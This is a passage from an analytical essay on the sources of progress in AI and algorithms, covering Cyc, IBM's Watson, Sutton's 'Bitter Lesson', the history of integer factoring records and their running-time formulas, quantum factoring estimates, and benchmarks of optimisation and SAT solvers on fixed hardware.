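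By 2017 Cyc had about 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules and other assertions, and had taken well over 1,000 person-years of work. Terms are not quite the same as frames, but the project had clearly reached its planned size, and it took at least five times the planned labour. Automated reading of text never replaced entering knowledge by hand. Cycorp, which Lenat founded to continue the project, sold Cyc for specialised uses. At the Cleveland Clinic, for example, it helped doctors ask questions in English about records of heart and chest surgery.

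Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called Cyc a catastrophic failure because it needed an endless supply of knowledge and could not develop by itself. Lenat continued to defend it, and in 2023, shortly before his death, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models could be made more trustworthy by borrowing from Cyc, which can set out each step of its reasoning. They may be right, but this is a much smaller role than the one Lenat had planned. Cyc's history counts against the prediction that a million or so handwritten entries would allow a program to acquire the rest, though it does not show that programs can do without common sense.

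### Watson's three ingredients

IBM's Watson, which won at *Jeopardy!* in 2011, took its knowledge from text that people had already written. A member of the team explains in an account published by NASA (2013) that the quiz's playful clues were too irregular to translate into axioms, the formal statements from which a logic program reasons. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that the team loaded encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and works of literature. The program then expanded this collection automatically by finding related web pages, cutting them into short passages and keeping the most informative ones.

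Watson could look up the answer directly in a handmade database for fewer than 2 per cent of clues. The clues were too varied for anybody to prepare for them all. In a sample of 20,000 clues, Ferrucci and colleagues found 2,500 different words for the kind of answer wanted, such as "maneuver", and the 200 most common covered less than half of the sample.

Text alone was not enough either. Before building Watson, the team spent four weeks adapting PIQUANT, an IBM program that was among the best of its kind, to *Jeopardy!*. The documents they gave it contained the answers to more than 90 per cent of the test clues, but PIQUANT answered only 13 per cent correctly. A longer effort would surely have raised the score, but most of the failures were on clues whose answers the program had stored and did not recognise.

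Watson proposed several hundred possible answers to each clue and gathered evidence for about a hundred of them. More than fifty components scored the evidence in different ways. For the clue "In 1594 he took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia", Watson's two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. A component that compared dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. Another part of the program combined the scores into a single confidence estimate for each answer, using weights learned from thousands of old clues.

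With a few exceptions, the Watson team accepted a new component only after showing that it improved the whole system's performance. Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013), in *Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, report that the full program answered 71.1 per cent of 3,508 unseen clues correctly, compared with 50.0 per cent without any of the evidence scorers. Yet removing any single scorer lowered the result by less than one percentage point. Watson's ability to judge evidence was spread over many small methods that partly duplicated one another, so no single missing idea explains it.

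On one processor, the finished program was too slow to compete with human contestants, who have about three seconds a question. Brown and colleagues give an average of 20 to 30 minutes a question, with some questions taking nearly two hours. Other accounts, including NASA's, give two hours as the usual time for an earlier version. Candidate answers can be scored separately, so the work divides easily among processors. Dow (2011), in *A Hardware & Software Overview*, counts 2,880 processor cores in 90 servers. The Computing Community Consortium reports an average of three seconds a question on this machine, 400 to 600 times faster than the single-processor average from Brown and colleagues. A single processor that doubled in speed every eighteen months would have needed about thirteen years to catch up.

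A slower machine would have given the same answers, but too slowly to compete on television. It would also have made the program much harder to develop. At 25 minutes a question, one processor would have needed 61 days to run a test of 3,500 clues, while the team's cluster of several hundred servers could finish in a few hours. The team ran over 7,000 experiments in about four years. If all had been that large, a single processor would have needed more than a thousand years to run them. The true total was probably smaller, but without parallel machines the team could not have tested Watson's components in this way, and Watson would have contained far less tested knowledge.

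### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, was critical of work like Lenat's. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that make good use of more computing power eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. He named search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving without limit as computing power grows.

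Part of Sutton's explanation is that researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, so adding their own knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. This helps at first, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile computing becomes cheaper, and a simpler method overtakes theirs. Sutton gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples, and concluded that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation".

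"The Bitter Lesson" is more useful as a guide to which methods succeed than as a criticism of the researchers whose methods lost. If Moravec was right that the typical AI program had about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, researchers who assumed constant computing power were correct for thirty years. MYCIN's builders had no general learning method that could have produced a specialist's knowledge of meningitis on a PDP-10. Watson fits Sutton's pattern more closely. It won at Jeopardy! in 2011 using fifty-odd handmade scorers, and within about a decade language models could answer such clues without them.

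The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work. Sutton had praised modern networks for recognising images, but people designed the first layers of those networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Learning this from examples would require many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's structure and label its training pictures, and Brooks thought labelling built in knowledge as much as writing a rule did.

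As an example of what the networks still lacked, Brooks described one that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign. No person would make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, and people can recognise a colour under different lighting. He also objected that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with the brain's 20, and that only very large companies could afford to train the largest networks.

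The two men disagree less about image recognition than the titles of their essays suggest. Sutton accepted that networks had a few built-in assumptions, including the one about position, and objected to building in detailed knowledge of what the world contains. Brooks was right that somebody has to choose those assumptions. But an assumption about position takes little effort to write and helps with every kind of object, whereas Cyc's staff had to write separate entries for water, money and milling machines. Brooks's warning that the approach was unsustainable has held up less well, since developers kept training ever larger models and produced much more capable systems.

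### Written knowledge and learned knowledge

Sutton's argument is strongest against knowledge that people write into programs by hand. A language model also contains an enormous amount of human knowledge, but acquires it by adjusting its internal values to predict text. The knowledge principle is compatible with this because it doesn't specify how a program should acquire knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that learning would not be an effective way to get the first large body of knowledge into a machine, and they mocked the hope behind "If only our neural net were big enough". Their claim about learning turned out to be wrong. Much bigger networks, trained on far more text, later acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge without a handmade foundation like Cyc.

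Sutton is unsure which side language models belong on. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Patel pointed out to him that people used his essay to justify making the models larger. Sutton agreed that the models were a way of using massive computation, but said they were also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected them to run out of human text and lose to systems that learn from their own experience, which would make the models another example of his lesson. He also denied that they have real goals or learn from what happens after they act.

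Patel asked why a system could not begin as a language model and then learn from experience. He said that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a program can compute the consequences of its assumptions but has to discover how the physical world behaves. He granted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said that it always had been in practice, and speculated that researchers become attached to it.

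His position has shifted somewhat since the essay. In 2019 he counted speech recognisers trained on huge datasets as successes of general methods, although people had produced the speech and usually the transcripts. If language models count as having built-in knowledge because they learn from human text, then so do those recognisers. The older distinction between what people write into a program and what it learns from data fits the record better. The idea that learning from experience will replace learning from text is still a forecast.

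This distinction also affects how much faster hardware can help a field that is short of knowledge. Cyc's planned rate was 2.5 entries an hour, and a computer a thousand times faster would have left its staff with nearly as much thinking and typing to do. A program that learns from text, however, can process more of it on a faster computer. Moravec could not give Hanson an example of a field short of knowledge that faster computers had helped. Language has since become one, though it also needed learning methods that worked at scale and a vast supply of digital text.

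## Factoring large integers: faster machines against better algorithms

The effects of faster machines, new methods and more text are hard to separate in language models, but factoring is a simpler case. Factoring an integer means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give it. For example, the prime factors of 15 are 3 and 5. A computer can multiply two 125-digit primes in far less than a second, but a research team needed several months and tens of thousands of machines to recover such primes from their 250-digit product.

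Anyone can check a proposed factor with one division, so the result of a factoring attempt is beyond dispute. The records are also well dated, thanks to cryptography. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced RSA, an encryption method that anyone able to factor a large published number could break. In 1991 their company began publishing numbers as factoring challenges, some with cash prizes. Most are named for their length in decimal digits, so RSA-250 has 250 digits, but a few are named for their length in binary digits, or bits. RSA-768 has 768 bits, which is 232 decimal digits.

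### Trial division and the quadratic sieve

The simplest method, trial division, tries 2, 3, 5 and each later prime until one divides the number N exactly. For 1,649, the first six primes fail and the seventh, 17, works, because 1,649 = 17 × 97. The search can stop at √N, because two factors larger than √N would have a product larger than N. When the two factors are about equally long, as in RSA numbers, the program has to search nearly that far, which takes about √N divisions, or 10⁵⁰ for a number of 100 digits.

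The mathematician Carl Pomerance devised the quadratic sieve in 1981. It looks for two squares, x² and y², whose difference is a multiple of N. Since x² − y² equals (x − y)(x + y), each bracket will then usually contain one of N's factors. To find such squares for 1,649, take the whole numbers just above its square root, which is about 40.6, and subtract 1,649 from their squares:

41² − 1,649 = 32 = 2⁵

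42² − 1,649 = 115 = 5 × 23

43² − 1,649 = 200 = 2³ × 5²

None of the results is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80², so (41 × 43)² − 80² is a multiple of 1,649. This difference equals (1,763 − 80) × (1,763 + 80). The first factor is 1,683, and a computer can very quickly find that the greatest common divisor of 1,683 and 1,649 is 17.

For a large number, the program collects many results that split entirely into small primes and discards the rest, such as 115, which has the factor 23. It then chooses some whose product is a square, so every prime in the product occurs an even number of times. In the example, 2 occurs five times in 32 and three times in 200, eight times in all. Once the program has more results than small primes, a suitable combination must exist, and the program can find one by solving a system of equations.

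The sieve makes the collecting fast. Because 5 divides the result for 43, it also divides those for 48, 53, 58 and so on, so the program can mark every fifth position without doing any division. Allowing more small primes makes usable results more common, but the program then needs more of them. At the best compromise, the number of operations is roughly

exp(√(ln N × ln ln N)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and exp its inverse. For 100 digits this comes to about 2 × 10¹⁵.

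### The number field sieve

The results that the quadratic sieve has to split are at least about half as long as N, and long numbers rarely consist only of small primes. The number field sieve, which grew out of an idea of John Pollard's in 1988, produces much shorter ones. It starts by choosing two polynomials that are both multiples of N at the same whole number m. For 1,649 and m = 11, one choice is

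x − 11 and x³ + 2x² + 6x + 10,

since the first is 0 at x = 11 and the second is exactly 1,649. The program then tries pairs of small whole numbers a and b, and computes one value from each polynomial:

a − 11b and a³ + 2a²b + 6ab² + 10b³.

The pair a = −1, b = 1 gives −12 and 5, which both split into small primes, so the program keeps it. As in the quadratic sieve, the program collects many such pairs and combines them into a difference of squares. Part of this combining takes place in a number field, an extended number system in which factorisation needs extra care. The method's advantage appears only with long numbers, so nobody would use it on 1,649. Its two values grow in length roughly as the two-thirds power of the length of N, whereas the quadratic sieve's results grow in proportion to the length of N.

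Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, give the running time as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

with a correction to the exponent that shrinks as N grows. They warn that this correction makes the formula inaccurate enough to hide quite large speed-ups. By the leading formulas alone, the number field sieve overtakes the quadratic sieve at about 124 digits. In practice, the record-setters changed methods between a 129-digit number in 1994 and a 130-digit number in 1996.

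### What a million-fold faster machine adds

Suppose a machine can just factor 100-digit numbers in the time available, and its successor is a million times faster. With trial division, the work grows tenfold for every two digits, so the faster machine can factor 112-digit numbers. For the sieves, the speedup lets the exponent in the formula rise by ln 1,000,000, or 13.8. The quadratic sieve's exponent rises from 35.4 to 49.2, which corresponds to about 175 digits, and the number field sieve's rises from 36.5 to 50.3, which corresponds to about 205 digits.

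| Method | New limit, in digits | Digits gained | Gain per year if speed doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial division | 112 | 12 | 0.4 |
| Quadratic sieve | 175 | 75 | 2.5 |
| Number field sieve | 205 | 105 | 3.5 |

The same hardware progress adds almost nine times as many digits to the largest integer that the number field sieve can factor as it does for trial division. Similarly, a search program that discards bad choices gains more from faster machines than one that doesn't.

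Measured times agree well with these formulas over short ranges. Hermann Stamm-Wilbrandt timed msieve, a program that uses the quadratic sieve by default, on a modern desktop processor. The program took 70 seconds to factor a 79-digit number, about 93 minutes for RSA-100 and nearly 14 hours for RSA-110. The times rose 80-fold and then 8.9-fold, close to the 89-fold and 8.4-fold increases given by the formula.

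But a better formula does not guarantee a faster program. For 34 years, the best running time proved for a factoring method without unproven assumptions had the same general form as the quadratic sieve's. In November 2026, according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), Google published a paper with an AI system's claimed proof of a running time in the number field sieve's form. Other mathematicians had yet to confirm it. The new formula has 105 where the number field sieve's has 1.923. For a 617-digit number, a size commonly used for encryption, its leading term comes to about 10¹⁹⁰⁰ operations, while trial division would need only about 10³⁰⁸. The result may matter to theorists, but it would not help anyone factor a number of that size.

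### The records

According to Grace, people in the 1970s could factor hard numbers of around twenty digits. Trial division could do this on the machines of the day, since it needs up to 10¹⁰ divisions, which would take a 1-MIPS computer about three hours at one division per instruction. MathWorld (2003) gives dates for the early challenge numbers, and *Integer Factoring Records*, from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, gives dates for the later ones up to 2020. The table shows the main steps.

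| Date | Number | Digits | Method | Machines or machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | RSA-100 | 100 | Quadratic sieve | A few days |
| April 1994 | RSA-129 | 129 | Quadratic sieve | About 1,600 machines over six months |
| August 1999 | RSA-155 | 155 | Number field sieve | Many machines over seven months, then nine days on a Cray supercomputer |
| May 2005 | RSA-200 | 200 | Number field sieve | A cluster of 80 processors, among others |
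| December 2009 | RSA-768 | 232 | Number field sieve | 2,000 core-years |
| December 2019 | RSA-240 | 240 | Number field sieve | 953 core-years |
| February 2020 | RSA-250 | 250 | Number field sieve | 2,700 core-years |
| 3 September 2026 | RSA-260 | 260 | Number field sieve | 4,900 GPU-days |
| 19 September 2026 | RSA-896 | 270 | Number field sieve | Up to 2,048 GPUs |

RSA-129 appeared in *Scientific American* in 1977 as a challenge to readers. More than 600 volunteers lent their computers for the search, and two of the machines were fax machines. The sieve suits shared work because each computer can look for usable results on its own and send them in. The final system of equations is harder to divide among many computers, so the organisers solved it on a parallel supercomputer.

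A core-year is one processor core working for a year, but the cores differ. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* gives the RSA-768 figure for a 2.2-GHz core, while the 2019 and 2020 figures are for a newer 2.1-GHz core. Of the 953 core-years for RSA-240, choosing the polynomials took 76, sieving took 794 and solving the equations took 83. The sieving found 8.9 billion usable pairs, a third of them duplicates. *RSA-250 Factored*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2020), repeats the team's figures for RSA-250, which were 2,450 core-years for the sieving and 250 for the equations. The total was 2.8 times that for RSA-240, and the formula gives 2.7.

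Between 1991 and 2009 the record grew by about seven digits a year, and over the next ten years by fewer than two a year. Hardware kept improving, but factoring RSA-240 took less than half as many core-years as factoring RSA-768 had. The slowdown therefore reflects how much computing people chose to devote to factoring as much as what was possible.

The factoring record stood at 250 digits for six and a half years. Then Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 without a new algorithm, as Root.cz reported in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. He moved the most demanding parts of an open-source number field sieve program to graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of simple operations in parallel, and AI programming agents helped him write and tune the code. The main computation took about two weeks and would have cost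 an estimated $414,000 at the prices he used. Sixteen days later, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored RSA-896 with help from the company's Claude model, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026).

At the end of November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, the 617-digit challenge number. No laboratory had claimed to have done so, and Germany's cybersecurity agency was still investigating. By the number field sieve's running-time formula, factoring RSA-2048 takes about 240 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-250. If computer speed doubled every eighteen months, faster hardware alone would take 57 years to make up that difference.

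### Old and new programs on the same processor

Separating better methods from better machines requires running the old and new programs on the same hardware. Boudot and colleagues, who factored RSA-240 and RSA-250, wrote that a comparison with RSA-768 "would have very limited meaning" after ten years. By the formula, RSA-240 is about 2.2 times harder than RSA-768, but it took less than half as many core-years, so each core-year accomplished about 4.7 times as much. That figure combines better software with cores that do more work per clock cycle.

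They used a related problem instead, the discrete logarithm. Here the task is to find an unknown power x when one knows only the remainder that gˣ leaves on division by a prime. A version of the number field sieve solves it, and the previous record, for a 768-bit prime, dated from 2016. Its sieving had taken about 4,000 core-years. The 2020 team happened to have processors of exactly the same model. They estimated that on these their program would have finished the sieving for their own, 240-digit problem in 3,100 core-years, although that problem is about 2.25 times harder. The gain from software is therefore

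2.25 × 4,000 ÷ 3,100 = 2.9.

Hardware doubling in speed every eighteen months would have taken a little over two years to provide the same improvement. The two records were about three and a half years apart, so software was improving not much more slowly than hardware. This is the cleanest comparison available, but it covers only a few years, and the factor of 2.25 comes from the formula.

Boudot and colleagues credit the improvement to a careful choice of settings and some tricks that specialists had known for years but rarely or never used in a record of this kind, rather than to a new theory. One trick tests large batches of numbers together for small prime factors. To choose the settings, the team sieved small samples and used them to simulate data for the whole computation. For RSA-240, this predicted the size of the final system of equations to within 17 per cent. Settings chosen through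 trials are tested knowledge, so this gain in software came partly from the computer time spent on those trials.

### Why nobody can divide the credit

In 2013, Grace tried to separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms over a longer period. She found that the factoring record had grown by about 5.5 digits a year since the 1970s. The processor time for each record had risen about ten-thousand-fold since 1990, even after adjusting for faster processors. Factoring is one of the six areas in her report, but she did not estimate how much of its progress came from hardware and how much from algorithms.

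Some of the difficulty comes from the data. The challenges set no time limit, so a team could factor a longer number by using more machines or waiting longer. Around 2000 the reports also switched from MIPS-years to years on a 1-GHz processor, and the two units can't be converted exactly. Grace wanted to know how many digits people could factor in a fixed time, or how much more work each additional digit normally requires, but could not find a satisfactory figure for either.

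How much a faster machine helps depends on the algorithm it runs, so better records would not solve the problem. If the largest numbers that can be factored have 100 digits, ten thousand times as much computing power adds 8 digits with trial division, 48 with the quadratic sieve and 65 with the number field sieve.

A rough comparison over the whole period makes this clearer. Trial division needs 10¹⁰ operations to factor a 20-digit number. With the computing used for RSA-250, about 2 × 10²⁰ processor cycles, it would have reached only 40 digits at one division per cycle. A modern program could probably factor a 59-digit number with roughly the original 10¹⁰ operations. Stamm-Wilbrandt's processor factored one in about a second, and a core of that kind executes something like 10¹⁰ instructions in that time.

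| | 10¹⁰ operations | 2 × 10²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Trial division | 20 digits | 40 digits |
| Modern sieves | 59 digits | 250 digits |

The combined gain is 230 digits. If the extra computing power comes first, it adds 20 digits and the algorithms add 210. If the algorithms come first, they add 39 and the computing power adds 191. Computing power therefore accounts for either 9 or 83 per cent of the gain, depending on the order.

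The logarithmic rule for dividing a speed-up between hardware and algorithms does not help here, because it assumes that a better program cuts the work by the same ratio at every size. The sieves save more as the number grows. They do roughly 10²⁰ times less work than trial division at 59 digits, and about 10¹⁰⁵ times less at 250 digits. The number field sieve's advantage over the quadratic sieve also depends on size, so a person with only a 1970s computer would have had little reason to prefer it.

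Modern software would have easily broken the factoring records of the 1970s. The 79-digit number that msieve factored in 70 seconds would take about eight days at 1 MIPS, or somewhat longer if the computer's small memory slowed the program. Large progress was therefore possible without faster machines, much as McCarthy believed of AI. But factoring RSA-250 would have taken the same computer more than five million years. Reaching 250 digits required both the new methods and an enormous increase in computing power.

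Credit for the 2026 record is just as hard to divide between hardware and algorithms. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, estimates in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation as RSA-250, which would be some 8,100 core-years. Lu used 4,900 GPU-days, or 13.4 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of about 600 of the earlier cores. The chips made this possible, but the existing software could not use them until Lu and his AI agents had rewritten it. Lu estimates that the practical cost of sieving fell about tenfold from the best results others had published.

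GPUs have also extended the range of the older quadratic sieve. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, by Christoph Heinrichs and Fabian Januszewski, describes a version that runs entirely on GPUs. In July 2026 they used it to factor RSA-155, nearly 27 years after that number was factored with the number field sieve. Few people had a reason to use the quadratic sieve on numbers that large once a better method existed, so the delay may overstate how much hardware it needed.

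### Better methods for a machine nobody has built

Quantum computing offers an example of algorithmic progress separate from hardware progress. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that such a machine could factor large numbers quickly. The largest number reliably factored with his method is 21, but researchers can still calculate how large a machine would be needed to factor a 2048-bit number.

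Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that the task would take 20 million qubits. They assumed that one operation in a thousand goes wrong, so most of the qubits are used to correct errors. The number of qubits multiplied by the running time was about a hundredth of what earlier estimates required. Gidney cut the number of qubits to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (2025), with the same assumptions about the hardware.

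Gidney's improvement makes the computation slower. The 2019 design used about 6,200 error-corrected qubits and 2.6 billion Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive of its basic operations, and would take eight hours. The 2025 design uses about 1,400 error-corrected qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, and would take up to a week. Doing more operations on a much smaller machine is a good tradeoff if qubits are the scarce resource.

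Moravec thought researchers needed powerful computers to try out rival methods. Gidney could compare methods without a usefully large quantum computer, because he could work out mathematically what each design would do and how many operations it would take. Few problems in AI allow this. Watson's builders, for example, had to run experiments to find out whether a new component helped. AI research therefore probably depends more on computing power than the factoring example suggests.

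### What factoring leaves out

A factoring program needs no knowledge about the world, only a number and the rules of arithmetic. The people who run it learn which settings work well, but these fit on a few pages. Factoring therefore cannot test Feigenbaum and Lenat's explanation of AI's slow progress.

The goal of factoring is also fully specified. One multiplication shows whether a pair of factors is correct, whereas even the specialists who judged MYCIN disagreed with each other. For much of what AI tried to do, such as holding a conversation or describing a scene, nobody could write down an exact test of success. Researchers had to work out what the program should do while also looking for a way to do it, and factoring records don't reflect that kind of work.

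## Optimisation, satisfiability and the wider record of algorithms

Since about 1960, oil companies and manufacturers have paid for programs that find the cheapest way to run their operations. The makers of these programs released new versions for decades, and researchers have timed old and new versions on the same machines.

### Linear and mixed-integer programming

In linear programming, the task is to make a total such as profit as large as possible while respecting limits that are all weighted sums. Suppose a workshop has 24 hours of labour and 6 sheets of plywood. A desk takes 6 hours and 1 sheet and earns $50. A cabinet takes 4 hours and 2 sheets and earns $40. With d desks and c cabinets, the workshop has to maximise

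50d + 40c, subject to 6d + 4c ≤ 24 and d + 2c ≤ 6.

The best answer is 3 desks and 1.5 cabinets, for $210. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 finds such answers by moving from corner to corner of the region the limits allow, looking for a better total.

Mixed-integer programming requires some of the amounts, such as the number of cabinets, to be whole numbers. This makes the problem much harder, because rounding can miss the best plan. Rounding down gives 3 desks and 1 cabinet, which earn $190, but 4 desks and no cabinets earn $200. Programs usually search for the best plan by branch and bound, which here means splitting the problem into two cases, at most one cabinet and at least two, and solving each as a linear program. With two or more cabinets the workshop can earn no more than $180, so a program that has already found the $200 plan can drop that case. Large problems can need hundreds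 of thousands of such splits.

### Bixby's comparisons

In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) reports that the simplex method had more room for improvement than many specialists thought in the mid-1980s. Between 1988 and 2004, better algorithms made the linear programming part of CPLEX, a commercial solver, about 3,300 times faster, while computers became about 1,600 times faster. Together these gains amount to a speedup of about 5.3 million times, and algorithms account for 52 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. The hardware gain is equivalent to a doubling of speed every eighteen months.

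Narendra Karmarkar set off the advance in 1984 with a theoretical result, a method that was fast both in theory and in practice. A commercial system based on it largely failed, but the method led to a successful family of related methods and revived work on the simplex method. Bixby saw essentially no further improvement in the standard algorithms for linear programming after 2004.

For mixed-integer programming, he ran 1,892 real problems through twelve releases of CPLEX on identical machines, with a limit of 30,000 seconds (just over eight hours) per problem. He multiplied the average improvements from each release to the next and got a total improvement of more than 29,000-fold. But *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a direct comparison by Lodi of the same first and last releases, from 1991 and 2007, that found an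 improvement of only 67.9-fold.

Most of this gap probably comes from the problems that Bixby left out. At each step he dropped every problem that neither release could solve in time. In Lodi's test, the first release solved 15 per cent of the problems and the last one 67 per cent, so Bixby's early factors describe a small set of easy problems and his later ones a larger and harder set. If he had kept every problem and counted each failure as 30,000 seconds, multiplying the factors from each step would have given the same result as a direct comparison, because he used geometric means. If the average step covered 41 per cent of the problems, halfway between 15 and 67, then 29,000 shrinks to 29,000^0.41, or about 68. The agreement is closer than one should expect from such a crude check, but it suggests that the two studies do not really conflict.

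Both numbers misstate the speedup. The direct comparison is too low because it counts eight hours for a problem that might have taken the old program a year. Bixby's total assumes that gains on the problems solvable at each stage would have carried over to all the others. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) adds that Bixby was the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells a solver, and had an incentive to show large gains.

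The largest single speedup, more than tenfold, came in 1998. Researchers had been publishing useful ideas for thirty years, and some had modified commercial programs to show that these ideas worked on real problems. The companies adopted almost none of them until CPLEX's developers set out to include as many as they could. Since the ideas were already known and the gain appeared on fixed hardware, the delay was largely in putting them into a usable program. None of the three explanations of AI's slow progress covers this kind of delay.

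Hardware had restricted the algorithms earlier. In the 1960s, one of the first branch-and-bound programs ran on an IBM 7094 that had only tape storage, so it had to follow each branch of the search to the bottom before trying another, which was very inefficient. Bixby writes that the next generation of computers let people try methods that would have been unworkable before, and Moravec argued much the same for AI.

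### From 82 years to one minute

The figure of a 43-million-fold speedup that Hanson quoted and Kurzweil later used comes from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin. He said that a production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003.

The 82 years appear to have been calculated rather than measured. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) reports that the solution time for a production-planning problem on a single 2-GHz processor fell from 29.8 days to 59.1 seconds. That is a factor of about 43,500, close to Grötschel's figure for algorithms. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, Grötschel's figure for processors, gives just under 82 years. Figures from a 2009 talk by Grötschel also fit. Grace calculated from them that the speed doubled every year from 1988 to 1997 and then grew 2.1-fold a year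 until 2003, which compounds to a factor of about 44,000. If Bixby and Grötschel were describing the same problem, the factor for algorithms comes from timing programs on one machine, while the factor for processors is a round estimate.

Even when timed perfectly, the speedup on one problem can be a poor guide to the speedup on others. Grace thought Grötschel had very likely chosen this problem because its speedup was large. Gains vary widely even among similar problems. Between 1988 and 2002, CPLEX became 4 times faster on the smallest of a family of military airlift problems and 1,695 times faster on the largest, which has 39 times as many constraints. Choosing a problem of a suitable size could therefore give almost any speedup between those two figures.

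The Grötschel figure nevertheless became influential. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology used it to support a claim that in many areas the gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that linear solvers are a single example and that other algorithms may not be like them.

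### Solvers from 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues tested leading solvers from several companies on many problems, with default settings and on the same modern computer. For each problem, they compared the best time from the solvers of about 2001 with the best time from those of about 2020. New algorithms made linear programming about 9 times faster and mixed-integer programming about 50 times faster. To measure the hardware separately, they ran one old program on 33 problems on both an 870-MHz Pentium III and the modern machine. The modern machine was 21 times faster on average, and between 16 and 47 times faster on individual problems. Another test found a 20-fold hardware speedup.

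| Problem | Period | Gain from machines | Gain from algorithms | Algorithms' share on a logarithmic scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1988–2004 | 1,600 | 3,300 | 52% | Bixby |
| One production-planning problem | 1988–2003 | 1,000 | 43,000 | 61% | Grötschel |
| Linear programming | 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 | 42% | Koch and colleagues |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 | 57% | Koch and colleagues |

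The figure of 50 leaves out some of the largest gains. In a standard test set, the new solvers could solve 149 problems that no old solver could finish in 24 hours, so nobody can calculate a ratio for them. But developers had tuned the newer programs on public test problems, which exaggerates their advantage. The new solvers could also use eight processor cores, while most of the old code could use only one. A gain from the extra cores counts as algorithmic here because programmers had to redesign the software to use them, but it also depended on newer chips.

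A 20-fold gain in two decades means that speed doubled only every four to five years. Chips kept improving, but mostly by adding cores, which an old program cannot use without a redesign. Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver in 2020 that used graphics processors. These processors suit dense tables of numbers, so they are a poor fit for solvers, which work mostly with tables full of zeros. Solvers have since begun to use them, and the survey *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* covers them among the newer techniques.

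According to Koch and colleagues, hard mixed-integer problems almost always become solvable because of a better algorithm. In their account, better algorithms and faster machines then both tend to shorten the solution time until the problem is easy, after which any speedup comes mostly from machines. The division of credit between algorithms and hardware therefore depends partly on when the measurements begin.

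### Satisfiability on fixed hardware

A satisfiability (SAT) problem is a list of conditions such as "A or B" and "not A or C". The task is to find out whether each letter can be set to true or false so that every condition is met. With 100 letters, there are about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false.

Grace studied competitions held in 2007, 2009 and 2011, in which organisers timed many solvers on a large set of industrial, handmade and random SAT problems. For industrial and handmade problems that appeared in consecutive competitions, the best solution time fell by 13 per cent a year between 2007 and 2009 and by 36 per cent a year between 2009 and 2011. Only the first improvement is purely algorithmic, because the organisers switched to newer processors with 16 times as much memory in 2011. At 13 per cent a year, solvers double in speed about every five years.

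Over both periods, solution times fell faster for harder problems, by 24 per cent a year for those that had initially taken more than 100 seconds and by 9 per cent a year for those that had taken less than one second.

Problems chosen after the fact give a very different impression. João Marques-Silva collected examples to illustrate the fast progress of SAT solvers. One took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and a hundredth of a second in 2001, a 180,000-fold speedup in seven years, though Grace could not establish what hardware he had used. Another was still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in every year he listed.

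*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a 2020 study in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran SAT solvers from 2019 on hardware from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so the newer algorithms helped about as much as the newer hardware. This agrees reasonably well with the competition results. An improvement of 13 per cent a year compounds to a 16-fold speedup in twenty years, not far from the 20-fold hardware gain that Koch and colleagues measured for a different kind of solver.

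### Grace's six areas and her warnings

Grace compared gains from algorithms and hardware in six areas: SAT, optimisation, factoring, physics simulations, machine learning, and games such as chess. She found that algorithmic gains were 50 to 100 per cent as large as hardware gains overall, but the estimates behind this finding vary widely in quality. For physics simulations, her source was a chart presented with little explanation in a report that argued for funding large-scale simulation.

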